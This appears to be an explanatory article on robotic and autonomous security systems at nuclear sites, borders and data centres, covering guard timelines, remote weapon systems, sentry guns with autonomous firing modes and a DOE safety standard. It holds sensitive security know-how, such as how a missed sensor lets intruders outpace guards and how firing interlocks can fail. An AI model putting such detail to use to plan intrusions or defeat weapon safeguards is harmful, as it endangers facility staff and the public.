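# Robotic and autonomous security systems in high-value facilities: lethal force, fail-safe design and human override

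## How high-value facilities are guarded, and what robots add

Robotic and autonomous security systems do part of a guard's work at places where a break-in could cause great harm, such as nuclear sites, fortified borders and large data centres. Many are unarmed and follow a route, watch, and report to people. Others are guns on powered mounts that a person aims and fires from a control room. A few guns can find and track a target without help, and some of those can also fire without a command.

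Security robots are newer than the guarding systems they are added to. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also tests alarms and barriers, dates its first perimeter with intrusion detection to 1949. The way that perimeter works explains why a facility would want a remotely operated gun and why the gun's operator has so little time.

### Detection, assessment, delay and response

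Physical protection means using sensors, barriers and guards to keep intruders away from something valuable. Its four parts are detection, assessment, delay and response. A sensor detects something, and an operator at an alarm console assesses it by looking at the video and deciding whether it is a threat. Walls, doors, fences and distance delay the intruder, and guards respond by intercepting and defeating him. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes essentially the same system in three parts, grouping cameras, sensors and alarms under detection.

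Assessment is a separate step because sensors react to many things besides intruders. The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021), a since-replaced order for the American nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, defined a nuisance alarm as one with a known and innocent cause, such as wind or lightning, and a false alarm as one with no known cause, which may point to a loose connection or a failing component. Guards therefore learn very little from an alarm until someone has looked. Sandia's slides state this as "no assessment = no detection", and also state that there is no delay without detection. A wall that takes ten minutes to breach gives guards no extra time to respond while nobody knows that anyone is breaching it.

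The whole design must therefore ensure that, counting from detection, the guards' time to reach the target, T<sub>G</sub>, is less than the delay remaining on the intruder's path, T<sub>R</sub>. The following example uses an invented break-in to show the arithmetic.

| Minutes after the fence | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The intruder crosses the fence and a sensor trips |
| 0:30 | The operator has checked the video and sends the guards |
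| 6:00 | The intruder reaches the nuclear material |
| 7:30 | The guards arrive |
| 9:00 | The intruder, if nobody has stopped him, has the material packed |
| 14:00 | The intruder, if nobody has stopped him, leaves the site |

If the intruder's task is to pack the material, T<sub>R</sub> is nine minutes and T<sub>G</sub>, including the operator's half-minute, is seven and a half, so the guards arrive with ninety seconds to spare. If the fence sensor misses him and the first alarm comes from a door he opens three minutes in, the guards still need seven and a half minutes. They arrive ten and a half minutes in, which is ninety seconds too late, even though every barrier delayed him for as long as it was designed to.

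Guards must arrive in time to interrupt an attack and then defeat the attackers. Analysts therefore calculate a security system's effectiveness (P<sub>E</sub>) by multiplying the probability of interrupting the attack (P<sub>I</sub>) by the probability of neutralising the attackers once interrupted (P<sub>N</sub>), or P<sub>E</sub> = P<sub>I</sub> × P<sub>N</sub>. If guards intercept 90% of attacks and win 90% of the fights that follow, the site's effectiveness is 0.81.

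### The design basis threat and denial

All of these numbers depend on who the intruder is, because a trained squad with explosives would produce a very different timeline from one man with bolt cutters. The regulator therefore specifies a design basis threat, which describes the attacker a facility must be able to defeat. According to Livermore, it covers the type, capabilities and intentions of potential adversaries.

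The Department of Energy keeps its design basis threat secret, but *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, described the May 2003 edition in outline. It assumed well-armed terrorists with paramilitary training who would attack without warning and were willing to die. It also allowed for insiders, people with authorised access who might help them. Government officials disagreed sharply about how many attackers to assume, partly because each extra attacker costs money to defend against. Some officials told GAO that the document was a "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against. A site that passes its tests has therefore shown that it can defeat the assumed attackers, whose strength depends partly on the budget.

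Current rules still use this approach but allow more local discretion. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order from August, keeps the design basis threat as the baseline for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency. The order requires the department's other branches to define adversaries site by site. For civilian reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules aim to protect against two design basis threats: radiological sabotage, and theft or diversion of nuclear material, according to its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). That document, a proposal from June, would replace many detailed requirements with performance targets.

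What counts as stopping the attacker in time? GAO described three answers that the Department of Energy has used, from the most lenient to the strictest:

- Containment with recapture: the intruders may get hold of the material, but the guards must keep them from leaving the site and take it back.
- Denial of task: the guards must stop the intruders before they complete a particular act, such as stealing a weapon.
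- Denial of access: the guards must stop the intruders before they can lay hands on the target at all.

For most valuables, containment is sensible because a thief who has picked up a painting has done no irreversible harm, and guards can still catch him at the gate. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are different because, as GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2017) notes, they can be used to build an improvised nuclear device. If intruders could build and detonate one on site, a cordon at the gate would protect nobody. An attacker who only wants to scatter radioactive material also has no need to leave.

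In October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Secretary of Energy ordered all the department's sites to plan for denial. The sites interpreted "denial" differently, and some estimated that full denial of access would cost them between $30 million and $200 million. The 2003 design basis threat replaced the order and specified which strategy applied to each kind of target. NNSA's undated web page *Physical Security Systems* later described the agency's policy as denial with "recapture and recovery" in reserve. The 2026 order leaves protection strategies to local plans that federal officials approve.

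In the invented break-in, the guards beat the containment deadline of 14:00 by six and a half minutes and the denial-of-task deadline of 9:00 by 90 seconds. At the same speed, they miss the denial-of-access deadline of 6:00 by 90 seconds. A site cannot count on outside help to make up the difference. Department officials told GAO that they expected any attack to be "short and violent" and over before outside responders could arrive.

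### Four kinds of machine

A site that needs to recover those ninety seconds can add barriers, station more guards closer to the target, or shorten the response in another way. Machines can help with each part of the system, but they differ greatly in what they do to people.

Patrol robots help with detection and assessment. They are usually unarmed, and they follow routes and send sensor data to human guards. When an alarm goes off, a robot can take a camera to the site so that a guard doesn't have to walk there. If the robot makes a mistake, a person still has to act on it before anyone is seriously harmed.

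A remotely operated weapon system, or ROWS, is a gun or other weapon on a powered mount that a person aims and fires from a control station elsewhere. It is part of response, and Sandia's slides also list it there, with the label "Dangerous toys". A gun that already covers the approach to the vault removes seven minutes of travel from the timeline, but the operator must still look at the screen, make sense of it and decide whether to shoot.

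A sentry gun is a fixed weapon that detects and tracks targets itself and may be able to fire without a command. It developed from the automatic guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles, where the target area is unlikely to contain an employee who could be mistaken for an intruder. The hardware may look much like a ROWS, and some remote guns also have software that holds their aim on a moving person, so it is more useful to distinguish the two by whether a person or the machine picks the target.

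The last kind of system fills a space with foam, smoke, an irritant or some other agent. Sandia classifies foams, obscurants and irritants as delay measures because they are meant to slow an intruder until guards arrive. Such a system does not select targets, so it affects everyone in the room, including a trapped technician. The harm depends on the agent and how long people are exposed to it.

Cost matters as well as time. After September 2001, GAO found, heightened readiness cost each Department of Energy site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, most of it overtime, and the long hours left guards tired and short of training. Cost is a bigger problem for builders of small reactors, who Sandia National Laboratories says must keep smaller guard forces to compete with other sources of energy. Sandia is also studying ROWS for the large reactors already running.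 In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), the press release for its June proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that the new standards would let operators "adopt the latest technologies and security strategies". The release names no weapon, but an operator short of guards might consider a ROWS.

### What happens if the person does nothing

Writers on automated weapons classify them by the human's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The quickest way to make these categories precise is to imagine that the person does nothing, perhaps because he is watching another screen or cannot decide.

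With a human in the loop, the machine fires only when a person commands it. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it, so the supervisor's inaction amounts to consent. With a human out of the loop, it also fires by itself, but nobody has a working chance to prevent it.

If the person overseeing the machine is distracted, a system with a human in the loop may therefore let an attacker reach the target, while one with a human on the loop may kill an electrician. A site that chooses between them is choosing which error it would rather risk when its people are slow to respond.

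Override is the wider term for any human act that stops, cancels or replaces what a machine is doing or about to do. An override button puts a supervisor usefully on the loop only if he has time to understand the situation and press it. If the gun fires two seconds after detection and he needs four seconds to understand what is happening, he is effectively out of the loop.

### Failing safe and failing secure

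Designers must choose in advance what state a security system enters when the power fails, a cable breaks or a computer hangs. The standard example is an electrically locked door. When the power fails, a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can escape a fire, while a fail-secure door stays locked so that the outage does not open the vault.

Designers can often make a door both secure and easy to leave through by fitting a lock that keeps it shut from the outside and a mechanical handle that always opens it from the inside. This works because a locked door is a passive barrier. It needs no power, judgement or operator to keep people out, and it does not harm someone who stands in front of it.

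A gun protects only by firing or by the credible threat that it will fire. A fail-safe gun must not fire when it loses power or its link to the control station, but this leaves the approach it covered open until guards arrive. A fail-secure gun would have to keep protecting that approach after losing contact with its operator, which means firing autonomously when nobody can view its sensor feed or command it to stop. A gun has no equivalent of a door's inside handle that would resolve this conflict between safety and security.

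Fail-safe is the natural choice where employees walk about, but a site that chooses it has to replace the protection it loses when a remote gun develops a fault. In its 2021 order, the Department of Energy called such stopgaps compensatory measures, meaning security activity that makes up for broken equipment until it works again. In practice this probably means sending guards, and a site that bought remote guns so that it could employ fewer guards has fewer to send.

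### Two kinds of wrong shot

A weapon can also hurt the wrong person while the power is on. Inadvertent firing is a shot nobody commanded, caused by a short circuit, radio interference or an elbow on a switch, for example. Mistaken engagement is a shot at the wrong target, whether a person commanded it or a machine selected the target as designed. For example, an operator might see someone running towards the vault with a long object, follow every step correctly, and shoot a maintenance worker carrying a pipe.

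Engineers have good ways to prevent inadvertent firing. They can put separate safeties at the control station and at the weapon, or require several distinct commands before a shot, so that no single fault or slip can fire it. These measures do little for the maintenance worker mistaken for an intruder, because the operator means to fire and will work three switches as deliberately as one. The extra steps may give him a moment to reconsider, but they tell him nothing new about the person on his screen, and a site under denial of access has little time to spare. Better identification would help, whether from a clearer image, a shouted challenge, a colleague's radio call, or a few more seconds to watch what the person does next.

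Whether a gun shoots the wrong person depends on its operator, on what he can see and on how long he has to look. A manufacturer may truthfully show that its gun will almost never fire by accident, and a listener may easily mistake this for proof that it will almost never shoot the wrong person.

The remaining question is whether a person can reliably authorise or stop lethal force in the time available. An operator authorising force must recognise an attacker and give the command before the attacker reaches the target. A supervisor must notice that the machine is about to make a mistake and intervene before it fires, so how long the supervisor has depends on how quickly the machine acts. Either person can fail by being too slow or by making the wrong decision, and measures that reduce one kind of failure tend to make the other more likely.

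## Guard robots and remote guns in service

For a security system to shoot an intruder, a person or machine must detect him, identify him, aim and fire. Machines already do much of the detecting. The robots and guns now in service differ mainly in how many of the other steps they automate.

### Patrol robots in the Nevada desert

The Nevada National Security Site, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons underground, covers more than 1,360 square miles. In 2010 NNSA began using a robot called MDARS (Mobile Detection Assessment Response System), a small driverless vehicle with sensors and video cameras, to patrol the site's remote areas.

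MDARS drives random patrols at up to 20 miles an hour and can run for more than half a day without refuelling, according to Security Magazine. It checks gates, locks and stored items by reading their radio tags. It needs a person only when it comes across someone or something suspicious. An operator in a command centre then assesses the situation from live video and, according to Route Fifty's *Robots guard nuclear test site*, can talk through the robot's loudspeaker or drive it by hand. Neither report mentions a weapon, so guards still have to go there if someone has to be stopped.

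General Dynamics Robotic Systems started work on the concept for the robot in 1993, and the Army developed it with Defense Department money. NNSA and another Energy Department office did not buy their first one until 2009, and they bought two more in 2010.

NNSA expected to avoid $6 million in infrastructure costs, plus $1 million a year in guard spending and equipment maintenance. Route Fifty gives these as savings per robot. NNSA made the predictions when the first robot had just started work. The $6 million is for towers, lights, cameras and trenches for buried cable that NNSA would otherwise have had to build across the desert. A compact site that already has cameras on every wall couldn't save that money, so the Nevada estimate is a poor guide to what a patrol robot is worth elsewhere.

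### Robot dogs at data centres

In 2026 the most visible new market for patrol robots is the data centre. Two American companies sell four-legged robots there, Boston Dynamics with Spot and Ghost Robotics with Vision 60. Most of the published figures come from their executives' interviews with Business Insider, and several other outlets have repeated them.

Much of Spot's work is closer to a caretaker's than a guard's. Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, describes a 1.5-million-square-foot site in Utah where the operator, Novva, uses a team of Spots to check equipment and warn technicians about overheating. According to Fortune (2026), Merry Frayne of Boston Dynamics said that data-centre customers also want the robots to map sites and monitor construction.

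Vision 60 mostly patrols outdoors along the perimeter and streams video to security staff, who watch it and decide how to respond. Michael Subhan of Ghost Robotics said a "handful" of data centres use it. Jacobs counts about 5,000 data centres in the United States.

A Spot costs between $175,000 and $300,000 and a Vision 60 at least $165,000, while a human guard costs about $150,000 a year, according to Small (2026), in *Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs*. Frayne says customers typically recover the price within two years, although Jacobs reports Frayne's figure as 18 months.

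If a robot replaced one guard and cost nothing to run, the cheapest Spot would pay for itself in 14 months and the most expensive in 24. The two-year claim is therefore consistent with a robot replacing one guard. It could also be true of a robot that replaces no guards but catches a failing power unit before it causes an outage. The published figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of saving.

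Subhan told Business Insider that Ghost Robotics' robots "augment the guard" and are not there to replace guards. But eWeek's *Meet the $300K Robot Dogs Guarding Massive Data Centers* quotes Subhan comparing the cost of two guards with that of one guard and a robot. A site that replaces one of its guards with a robot should expect to detect more intruders but have fewer people to intercept them.

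All of these prices and savings come from companies that sell the robots. The simple comparison with a guard's pay also leaves out maintenance and the wages of whoever watches the video.

### Software that dismisses alarms

Knightscope, another American company, sells a patrol robot called the K5 for car parks, campuses and walkways. It moves at walking pace, records in all directions, recognises people and licence plates, and lets a remote guard speak to people nearby. The company is still developing a faster model, the K7, for large outdoor sites. *The Autonomous Security Force*, a Knightscope sales page from 2026, claims 434 clients in 42 states.

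The more important change is in the software between the robots and the staff. Knightscope says that "AI agents" sort incoming alerts and close the routine ones before anyone sees them, and that 90% of alerts are noise. Cameras can also direct one another, robots can move towards a signal, and recorded warnings can play, all without human involvement. A human analyst verifies every event that the software passes on, and a supervisor decides whether to escalate. Human guards, some armed, go to the scene.

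Vision models, which are software trained on large numbers of images, are routinely used to recognise people and licence plates in pictures. Knightscope does not say what kind of model its agents use, so it is unclear whether language models, the technology behind chatbots, do any of the sorting.

Closing an alert is a form of assessment, and all the later steps depend on it. If a site gets 1,000 alerts in a night and the software closes 900 of them, the analyst verifies only the other 100. If one of the 900 was a man climbing the fence, nobody will check. A buyer would want to know how often the software closes a real alarm, but Knightscope doesn't give that figure alongside its 90%.

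The filter may still be useful, because a person who has to look at 1,000 alerts will probably miss some too, and may miss more than the software does. But even if a human verifies every escalated event, that person doesn't see the events the software wrongly filters out. With an unarmed system, the main consequence of such a mistake is a missed intruder. If a site put the same filter in front of a remotely operated gun, the software would also determine which people the operator sees.

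### From alarm to shot

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee was the first site in the American nuclear weapons complex to deploy a ROWS, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites*. Precision Remotes, a California company, invented the system, and Sandia adapted it for nuclear sites and tested it against mock attackers. American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant*, a summary of a September 2005 news story, describes machine guns in hard cases that open like clam shells. Officers can control the guns with a joystick from up to a mile away.

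The Nevada Test Site also chose remote guns. *NTS Security Upgrades in Full Swing*, an article about the site's plans up to 2010, lists 22 technologies for its Device Assembly Facility, including MDARS, long-range radar, chemical sensors and towers with ROWS. Stephen Scott, an NNSA engineer there, called the process "selective shopping" because each purchase had to fit the site's overall defensive strategy.

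Sandia's account of Y-12 covers the equipment and the staffing, but not every action between an alarm and a shot. Two other documents help to fill in the order. One is a voluntary standard for vendors, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008). The other is an Air Force article by Savarese (2012), in *New technology advances defense, protects Airmen*, about similar guns at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Put together, they give roughly this sequence, although the details will differ between sites:

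1. A sensor trips and sets off an alarm in the control room.
2. The gun may turn towards the alarm. The standard allows a sensor to turn the mount without asking the operator, as long as the gun's safeties stay on. Alternatively, the system may propose the movement and wait for him to accept it. He must be able to interrupt any movement.
3. Two people bring the system into action. Sandia says that the Y-12 guns need two people "for safety", and Savarese describes "dual control" at Warren. Neither explains how the two divide the work.
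4. The case opens, if the gun has one, and the operator gets a live picture. At Warren each gun has a wide-angle camera, a thermal camera and a scope.
5. The operator looks at the person on the screen and decides whether he is an enemy.
6. The operator aims with a joystick or a controller like those for video games, and electric motors move the gun.
7. The operator fires. The standard requires separate commands to enable, arm and fire the weapon, so that no single fault or slip can cause a shot.
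8. The operator keeps watching, and stops firing when the threat is over. If he hands back control of the gun, its safeties come on automatically.

Automation helps the operator detect a person, point the gun in roughly the right direction, and move it precisely where he wants it, but it doesn't help him identify the person. The standard also prohibits a ROWS from firing except on a human operator's command.

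The U.S. Department of Energy's standard DOE STD-1047-2008 becomes binding only when a contract or another official document adopts it. The department's notice *PJS to Revise DOE STD-1047-2008* proposes updating the standard for changes in technology, manufacturing and agency needs since 2008.

### What the remote operator gains and loses

Nelson and Carlson, in *Intelligent Targeting for a Remotely Operated, Rapid Aiming Weapon Platform*, describe Sandia's tests of TRAP, an early remotely operated gun from Precision Remotes. It shot about as accurately as a trained marksman but took up to three times as long to get onto a target. Even well-trained operators found it hard to follow a moving target with a joystick, so the researchers set out to automate targeting. Because they had no TRAP available for the laboratory, they built a faster platform that imitated it.

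Sandia later described the Y-12 guns more favourably, saying that their accuracy approaches and sometimes exceeds that of the best human snipers. Both statements could be true. A powered mount improves accuracy by removing hand tremor and fatigue, but the operator still has to find a moving person through a camera. If a marksman needed two seconds to do this, a remote operator who was three times slower would need six. That delay matters in a gunfight, but it is short compared with the seven minutes the guards spent travelling in the invented break-in.

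Steve Scott, a manager at Sandia, argues that an operator who is out of danger is under less stress and so makes better decisions about when to shoot. This is plausible, because a guard who thinks he is about to be shot has a strong reason to fire early. But Sandia's account includes no measurements of decisions to support it. Distance also has drawbacks, since the operator sees only what the cameras show, while a guard on the spot might recognise a colleague's voice or walk. Airmen at Warren train with live ammunition partly so that they remember what the controller does. One told Savarese that the cameras visibly shake when the gun fires.

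Supporters of remote guns also like that one person can cover several places. Sandia National Laboratories' product page *Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* uses the slogan "One Operator, Multiple Weapons". In *Remote Target Engagement System (RTES) Generation 4 ("Gen 4")*, Klingler, Morrison and colleagues (2021) explain that newer software from the laboratory lets one or more consoles control many guns at once. They describe its purpose as "final access denial", which recalls the strictest of GAO's three protection strategies. The Air Force also calls its guns at Warren RTES. Workman (2016), in *Intrusion Detection System Technician*, shows airmen servicing RTES towers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota.

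More guns give the operator more places to look and shoot from, but he still has to judge one person at a time. Under the 2008 standard, several guns may cover a single target, but each operator may fire at only one target at a time. He may program the guns to fire at several targets in sequence only if he decides on each target individually and can still stop. If attackers appear at three doors at once and he needs 10 seconds to identify each group, he won't start looking at the third group until 20 seconds have passed. A second console would shorten the wait only if the site paid someone to operate it.

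As with the robot dogs, it is unclear whether remote guns replace guards. When Y-12 got its guns, NNSA's Jerry Paul called them "a force multiplier" and said they were not a replacement for guards, but Nelson and Carlson had listed a smaller security force among the technology's benefits.

On an ordinary day, the equipment serves mostly as cameras. In *Always Watching, Always Lethal*, Carter interviewed an airman at Warren who monitors alarms at the weapons storage area and sends out guards. The airman scans the area and follows weapons as crews move them, using a training version of RTES that gives him the view without making the guns live.

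### Sentry guns on the Gaza border

Published accounts give people nearly the same role in Israel's Sentry Tech as in an American ROWS, although Sentry Tech looks more automatic. Rafael, an Israeli arms company, finished developing it in 2007. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes it as a set of machine guns on towers along the Gaza border fence that observers in a command centre activate. The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* reports that the observers are all female soldiers, aged 19 and 20. They identify anyone suspicious who approaches the fence, and fire if an officer authorises it.

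The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) classifies it as a robotic sentry weapon. But SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) reports that its software can only alert an operator to a person in the area. The operator then takes control, can speak to and warn the person through the gun's audio equipment, and decides whether to shoot. Given how armies currently use such guns, SIPRI suggests that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name.

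Asking an officer adds a second opinion but takes time. Israeli sources have reportedly put the whole authorisation process at under two minutes. In the hypothetical break-in, the intruder reaches the nuclear material six minutes in, so there would be time to ask if the fence alarm detected him, but not if the first sensor to detect him were on the vault door. Observers who can watch somebody cross open ground towards a border can more easily wait for an officer than a guard whose first warning comes from inside the building.

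Israel has since tried remote guns much closer to where people live. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) describes turrets that soldiers fire from inside a guard tower. The army said it was testing them and using only tear gas, sponge-tipped bullets and other crowd-control weapons that it calls non-lethal. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist, said residents of Hebron feared misuse or hacking and resented having weapons tested on civilians. Almost everyone within range in a town is a bystander, so identifying a target is much harder than at a fence that people rarely approach.

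The Jaguar, another Israeli machine, is a six-wheeled patrol robot that drives itself over rough ground and carries a machine gun on a remote weapon mount, according to The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?*. The driving and the gun can be separate systems, so a person may still control the gun on a vehicle that does all of its own driving.

### Can the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

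Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's arms subsidiary, developed the best-known sentry gun, the SGR-A1, for South Korea's border with the North. Its cameras, heat detectors and motion detectors can find a person up to two miles away in daylight. It can issue a spoken warning and recognise raised hands as surrender, and it carries a light machine gun. Observers disagree about whether it can fire without a command.

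Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, sets out the case that it can:

- Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot must therefore be able to make it.
- A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research states that the gun has an autonomous function.
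- Ronald Arkin, a prominent roboticist, and several large news organisations have said the same.

Samsung denies that the gun can fire on its own. In 2007 *Popular Science* reported the company's position that a person must turn a key before pressing the fire button. Huh Kwang-hak, a spokesman, said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". SIPRI agrees and says the gun can only alert an operator. It adds that each gun reportedly needs both an operator and a commander. Army Technology, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, likewise describes a robot that can be ordered to open fire.

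Yoo's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer who had designed the gun to require a human decision could also say that a human "should" decide. The university report is more direct, but Velez-Green doesn't say whether its researchers examined the gun or relied on published descriptions. News organisations often repeat one another, so a long list of them may amount to only one or two independent sources. But Samsung has an obvious reason to deny an ability that would bring it bad publicity, as Velez-Green points out.

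Both sides may also be right about different versions. A prototype might have had an automatic mode that the army's guns lacked, or the mode might have existed in the software but nobody switched it on. Velez-Green concludes that the conflicting reports leave the matter uncertain, and SIPRI's later account does not seem to settle it.

Sources also disagree about where the gun was used. Velez-Green reports that several units were operating in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. SIPRI says that South Korea never fielded it there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons in the zone, and that the army tested it in Iraq and Afghanistan instead. Army Technology places a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the zone, which some writers might count as inside the zone. The gun was out of service by 2017.

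Velez-Green supports such guns for this border, and his argument depends heavily on the location. He thinks a human on the loop defends better than a human in the loop, because simultaneous attacks could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and a sniper might escape in the moment that approval takes. The gun could shoot an innocent person, but he argues that there are no civilians in the zone, so Samsung's engineers could program it to treat any human there as an enemy.

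He also concedes that a supervisor probably couldn't foresee a wrongful shooting in time to prevent it. The supervisor could switch the gun off afterwards, so even in a sympathetic account, the override limits how many people the gun wrongly kills but doesn't reliably save the first. A nuclear plant or data centre has employees, contractors and visitors on site, so a gun there could not treat every human as an enemy.

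### A gun with a choice of modes

There is much less doubt about the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM. SIPRI reports that the gun originally carried out every step by itself, from detection to firing. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then gave it three modes, with the human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

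The table applies the earlier test, in which the person responsible does nothing, to the guns described so far.

| Gun | Who decides that someone is a target | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ROWS that follows the 2008 standard | The operator | No shot |
| Sentry Tech | The observer, with an officer's approval | No shot |
| SGR-A1, according to Samsung | The operator | No shot |
| SGR-A1, according to Velez-Green's sources | The gun, under supervision | The gun can fire |
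| Super aEgis II, human-in-the-loop mode | The operator | No shot |
| Super aEgis II, other two modes | The gun | The gun can fire |

DODAAM says that all its current users have chosen the mode with a human in the loop. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from the seller, and an owner could presumably change the mode without replacing the gun. An outsider could not tell which mode the turret was in by looking at it.

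The Super aEgis II is the closest documented case of a gun that can fire autonomously being used at an ordinary high-value facility. SIPRI cites reports that it protects air bases and some critical infrastructure in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but doesn't say whether any of that infrastructure is private. Knightscope's human guards may carry weapons, but its robots have cameras, lights and loudspeakers, and the robot dogs at data centres are used as mobile sensors. None of these accounts identifies a private facility that uses an armed autonomous robot.

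### When the target is a drone

Facilities also have to deal with drones, which can fly over fences. Crews (2018) reports in *NNSA Deploys Counter-UAS System at Los Alamos Facility* that NNSA set up a counter-drone system at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in 2018. Michael Lansing, the laboratory's head of security operations, said his staff could detect and track a drone and, if it posed a threat, disrupt its controls, take it over, or use reasonable force to damage or destroy it. NNSA intended the system as a model for Y-12, the Nevada site and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. Crews does not specify how much of the detection and response is automatic.

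The case for automation is stronger against drones than against intruders on foot. A drone can be small and fast, which makes it hard to follow with a joystick, and a mistake may destroy a hobbyist's drone rather than kill a person. Stray bullets and falling drones can still hurt people, however. Jamming the drone or taking over its controls avoids the bullets, but the drone may still crash.

People still practise finding, following and shooting at aerial targets by hand. U.S. Department of War photographs from May 2026 show an airman in Wyoming flying a drone with balloons attached so that others can practise this. The Army is automating part of this work. *Armaments Center's new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones* (Kowal, 2026) shows a vehicle on which the Army is testing new software for a remotely operated gun. The claim that the system can defeat drones comes from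 the Army itself, and a test on a vehicle is only indirect evidence about guarding a building.

In May 2025, Ukraine presented Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that uses radar to find drones and has reportedly shot down an attack drone without human input. Its makers designed it to protect towns, where stray bullets might hit the people it defends. A facility that let such a gun fire automatically would have to make sure that it could never misidentify a worker on a roof as a drone.

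## Engineering rules against an unintended shot

A gun on a motorised mount poses hazards that a hand-held rifle does not. A short circuit could fire it, a slow radio link could deliver a command several seconds late, and an operator a mile away could swing the barrel into a technician repairing the gun. The U.S. Department of Energy standard DOE-STD-1047-2008 addresses these hazards.

The standard's overall safety philosophy is that no single action or event may cause the weapon to fire inadvertently. It also requires that only a human operator's command fire the weapon, which rules out any sentry gun that fires autonomously. The South Korean Super aEgis II, for example, could comply only in its human-in-the-loop mode, if at all.

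The standard covers weapons that aim at a particular point, from stun guns to machine guns. It leaves out foams, explosives and other devices that act on everyone in a space. A separate document, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Lethal Activated Denial Systems* (2010), sets minimum safety features for the lethal ones.

### Who has to follow the standard

The writing team included staff from Sandia, Y-12, the Air Force, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Prairie Island nuclear plant, as well as Precision Remotes, the company that invented the Y-12 guns. They listed the features that users and safety staff most often asked for, so that vendors could build to one set of requirements for all American customers. The rules are practical, but they reflect what experienced buyers and makers could agree on, and the paper cites no accident data or trials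 to show that they are enough.

The standard is voluntary until it is adopted, so the department recommends that its sites write it into their purchase requisitions. A vendor who claims that a gun complies must meet every specification and acceptance test or disclose any that the gun fails. Adopting a standard by contract is ordinary practice. For example, the department's contract with Fermilab, a physics laboratory, lists a standard on hoisting and rigging.

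The U.S. Department of Energy's orders do not adopt its own standard for remotely operated guns, *DOE-STD-1047-2008, Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008). The standard's catalogue entry shows no directive that invokes or references it. The department's 2021 order on physical protection made standards mandatory for vault construction and burglar-alarm switches, but not for remotely operated guns. The August 2026 order that replaced it invokes no technical standard outside its own reference list, which does not include the gun standard.

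A site could still bind itself to the standard through its security plan. Under the 2026 order, an approved plan has the force of a department order, so a commitment in the plan to follow the standard would presumably be enforceable. Outsiders usually cannot read these plans, so they cannot tell how many guns comply. Other rules, including federal regulations on worker safety and quality assurance, apply regardless. The 2026 order exempts activities that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates, so civilian reactors would need some other reason to adopt the standard.

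The gun standard is also old. The U.S. Department of Energy approved it on 3 September 2008, and the department's catalogue still listed it as current in September 2025. An order calls for technical standards to be reviewed every five years, according to a notice about an electrical safety handbook in *RevCom*, the department's system for commenting on documents. On that schedule, the gun standard was due for its third review in 2023.

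The proposal to revise it came a few months later, on 6 March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy staff page *Diane Johnson*. According to the notice in the department's *RevCom*, the revision would catch up with technology, remove dated terms and set out what the department expects of those who obtain and use these weapons.

Such a notice is the first of several steps, according to the American Nuclear Society's *EHSS and the DOE’s Technical Standards Program* (2026). The justification takes 15 business days, and then somebody has to write a full draft. Review and comment take 90 days, negotiation over the comments 30, and final approval 10. The total is about five months, plus the time spent writing the draft. Any one programme manager can halt a standard at the end by rejecting it, which Larry Perkins, a department official, called a "veto process".

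Thirty-one months after the proposal, no finished revision or withdrawal appears to have come out, so the 2008 text still stands. It refers buyers to the 2000 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, although a newer edition was published in 2010. Its clause on weapon enclosures also cites the wrong paragraph for the definition of a safe configuration.

### Three commands for one shot

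The standard's main defence against inadvertent firing is to require three commands. The operator first enables the system, which allows him to arm it. Arming releases the safeties and, if the chamber is empty, readies a cartridge. He can give the command to fire only after the system is armed.

The arm, enable and fire commands must be separate and independent, and no single fault may produce or imitate two of them. If a damaged circuit in an idle gun sends a false "arm" signal, the gun still lacks the commands to enable and fire. The standard puts the chance of all three failing at once below one in a million. That figure depends on the commands actually being independent.

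At least one command must close its own hard-wired electrical or optical circuit, and that circuit must control the power as close to the trigger as practicable. This protects against faults in the software and in the rest of the wiring, because the trigger mechanism has no power while the circuit is open, whatever commands a computer sends over the network.

These rules protect an idle gun better than a live one. Once the operator has enabled and armed the weapon and is deciding whether to shoot, only the fire command is missing, and one slip of the finger or one fault that imitates the command could supply it. The standard does not specify which of the three commands must use the hard-wired circuit. A software error alone cannot fire an armed gun if the designer hard-wires the fire command, but it could if he hard-wires only the enable command, because the operator has already closed that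 circuit.

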